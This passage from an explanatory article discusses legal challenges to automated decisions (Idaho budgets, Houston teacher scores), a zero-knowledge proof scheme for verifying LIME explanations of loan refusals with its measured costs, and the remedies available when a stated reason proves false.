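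Sixteen people brought the Idaho case on behalf of everyone in the program, and by March 2016 their lawyers' fees had reached $400,234. Hardly anyone could afford that to challenge a single budget. Both cases also relied on the constitutional right to due process, which applies to public bodies, so someone refused by a private lender would have to rely on a different law.

### A proof that comes with the explanation

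The Houston teachers could not check their scores without information that SAS wanted to keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof could remove part of that conflict. Yadav and colleagues built a system that attaches such a proof to an explanation made with LIME, the method that tests altered copies of an applicant's record. For a loan it would work like this:

1. Before it sees any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its model. It also commits to the settings it will use for LIME, or publishes them.
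2. The applicant sends her record and a random number. The lender combines her number with one it has already committed to, and the result determines the altered copies, so the lender can't keep trying until it gets a convenient explanation.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof.
4. Her computer checks the proof against the commitment.

If the check succeeds, the applicant knows that the lender ran LIME correctly on the model it committed to for everybody's decisions. The lender can't explain why it refused her by using a different model that looks fairer.

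The researchers measured the cost on a server with 64 processors and 256 gigabytes of memory:

| | Standard LIME | Version that first finds the nearest approval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

If a lender received 2,000 applications a day, processing them at 1.17 minutes each would take 39 hours of server time, so two such servers could handle them. But these neural networks were tiny, with two layers of 16 units, and used only 14 to 23 facts about each person.

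Yadav and colleagues knew of no earlier system that proved explanations. They acknowledge that their system's main weakness is that a lender could train a biased model so that LIME gives explanations that hide its bias. The proof would still be valid, because the lender did run LIME on that model. To rule this out, the lender would also have to prove how it trained the model, and other researchers have studied such proofs.

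A valid proof, like a sealed log entry, can rest on wrong data about the applicant. It also doesn't show whether LIME picked the right facts to put in a letter. Its main use is to stop a lender from inventing or adjusting an explanation after seeing who applied.

### What happens when a reason fails

If a test shows that a stated reason is false or that nobody can check it, the law can respond in several ways:

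| Consequence | What the person gains | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected notice | A reason she can check | The refusal stands, and the new reason may also be false | Idaho's budget notices |
| Fresh decision | A second chance without the error | The deployer can refuse her again for another reason | Imran Ilyas's visa application |
| Presumption against the deployer | The deployer has to prove its account | She may win even if the refusal was sound | Colorado's October draft, on whether software influenced a decision |
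| Ban on using the system | The system can't be used against her again | It may come too late for people already refused | Houston's teacher scores |

A fresh decision is usually the best remedy for a wrong fact. Once the lender deletes the repaid car loan, it can run the application again the same day.

If an auditor finds that the lender blamed the woman's debts for a refusal based on her postcode, a corrected notice is too weak a remedy, because the lender would risk only having to write a second letter. A presumption against the refusal is more suitable, since the lender has the records and can defend the decision if it was sound. Winmill's order in Idaho had a similar effect. It restored people's budgets to their earlier level until the state produced an adequate notice, so the state paid for the delay instead of the people who needed care.

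A ban makes most sense when the fault affects everyone, as it did in Houston, where no teacher could check any score. But whatever replaces the system may be no easier to check. A head teacher's opinion of a lesson can be as hard to disprove as a secret formula. The Houston settlement partly allowed for this by banning the scores only for as long as teachers were unable to test them.

Regulators can also impose fines, which may deter other companies but don't by themselves reverse a refusal. HmbBfDI considerably reduced the Hamburg company's fine because the company had cooperated and worked to improve how it answers customers. Those improvements may help the next person who asks for a reason.
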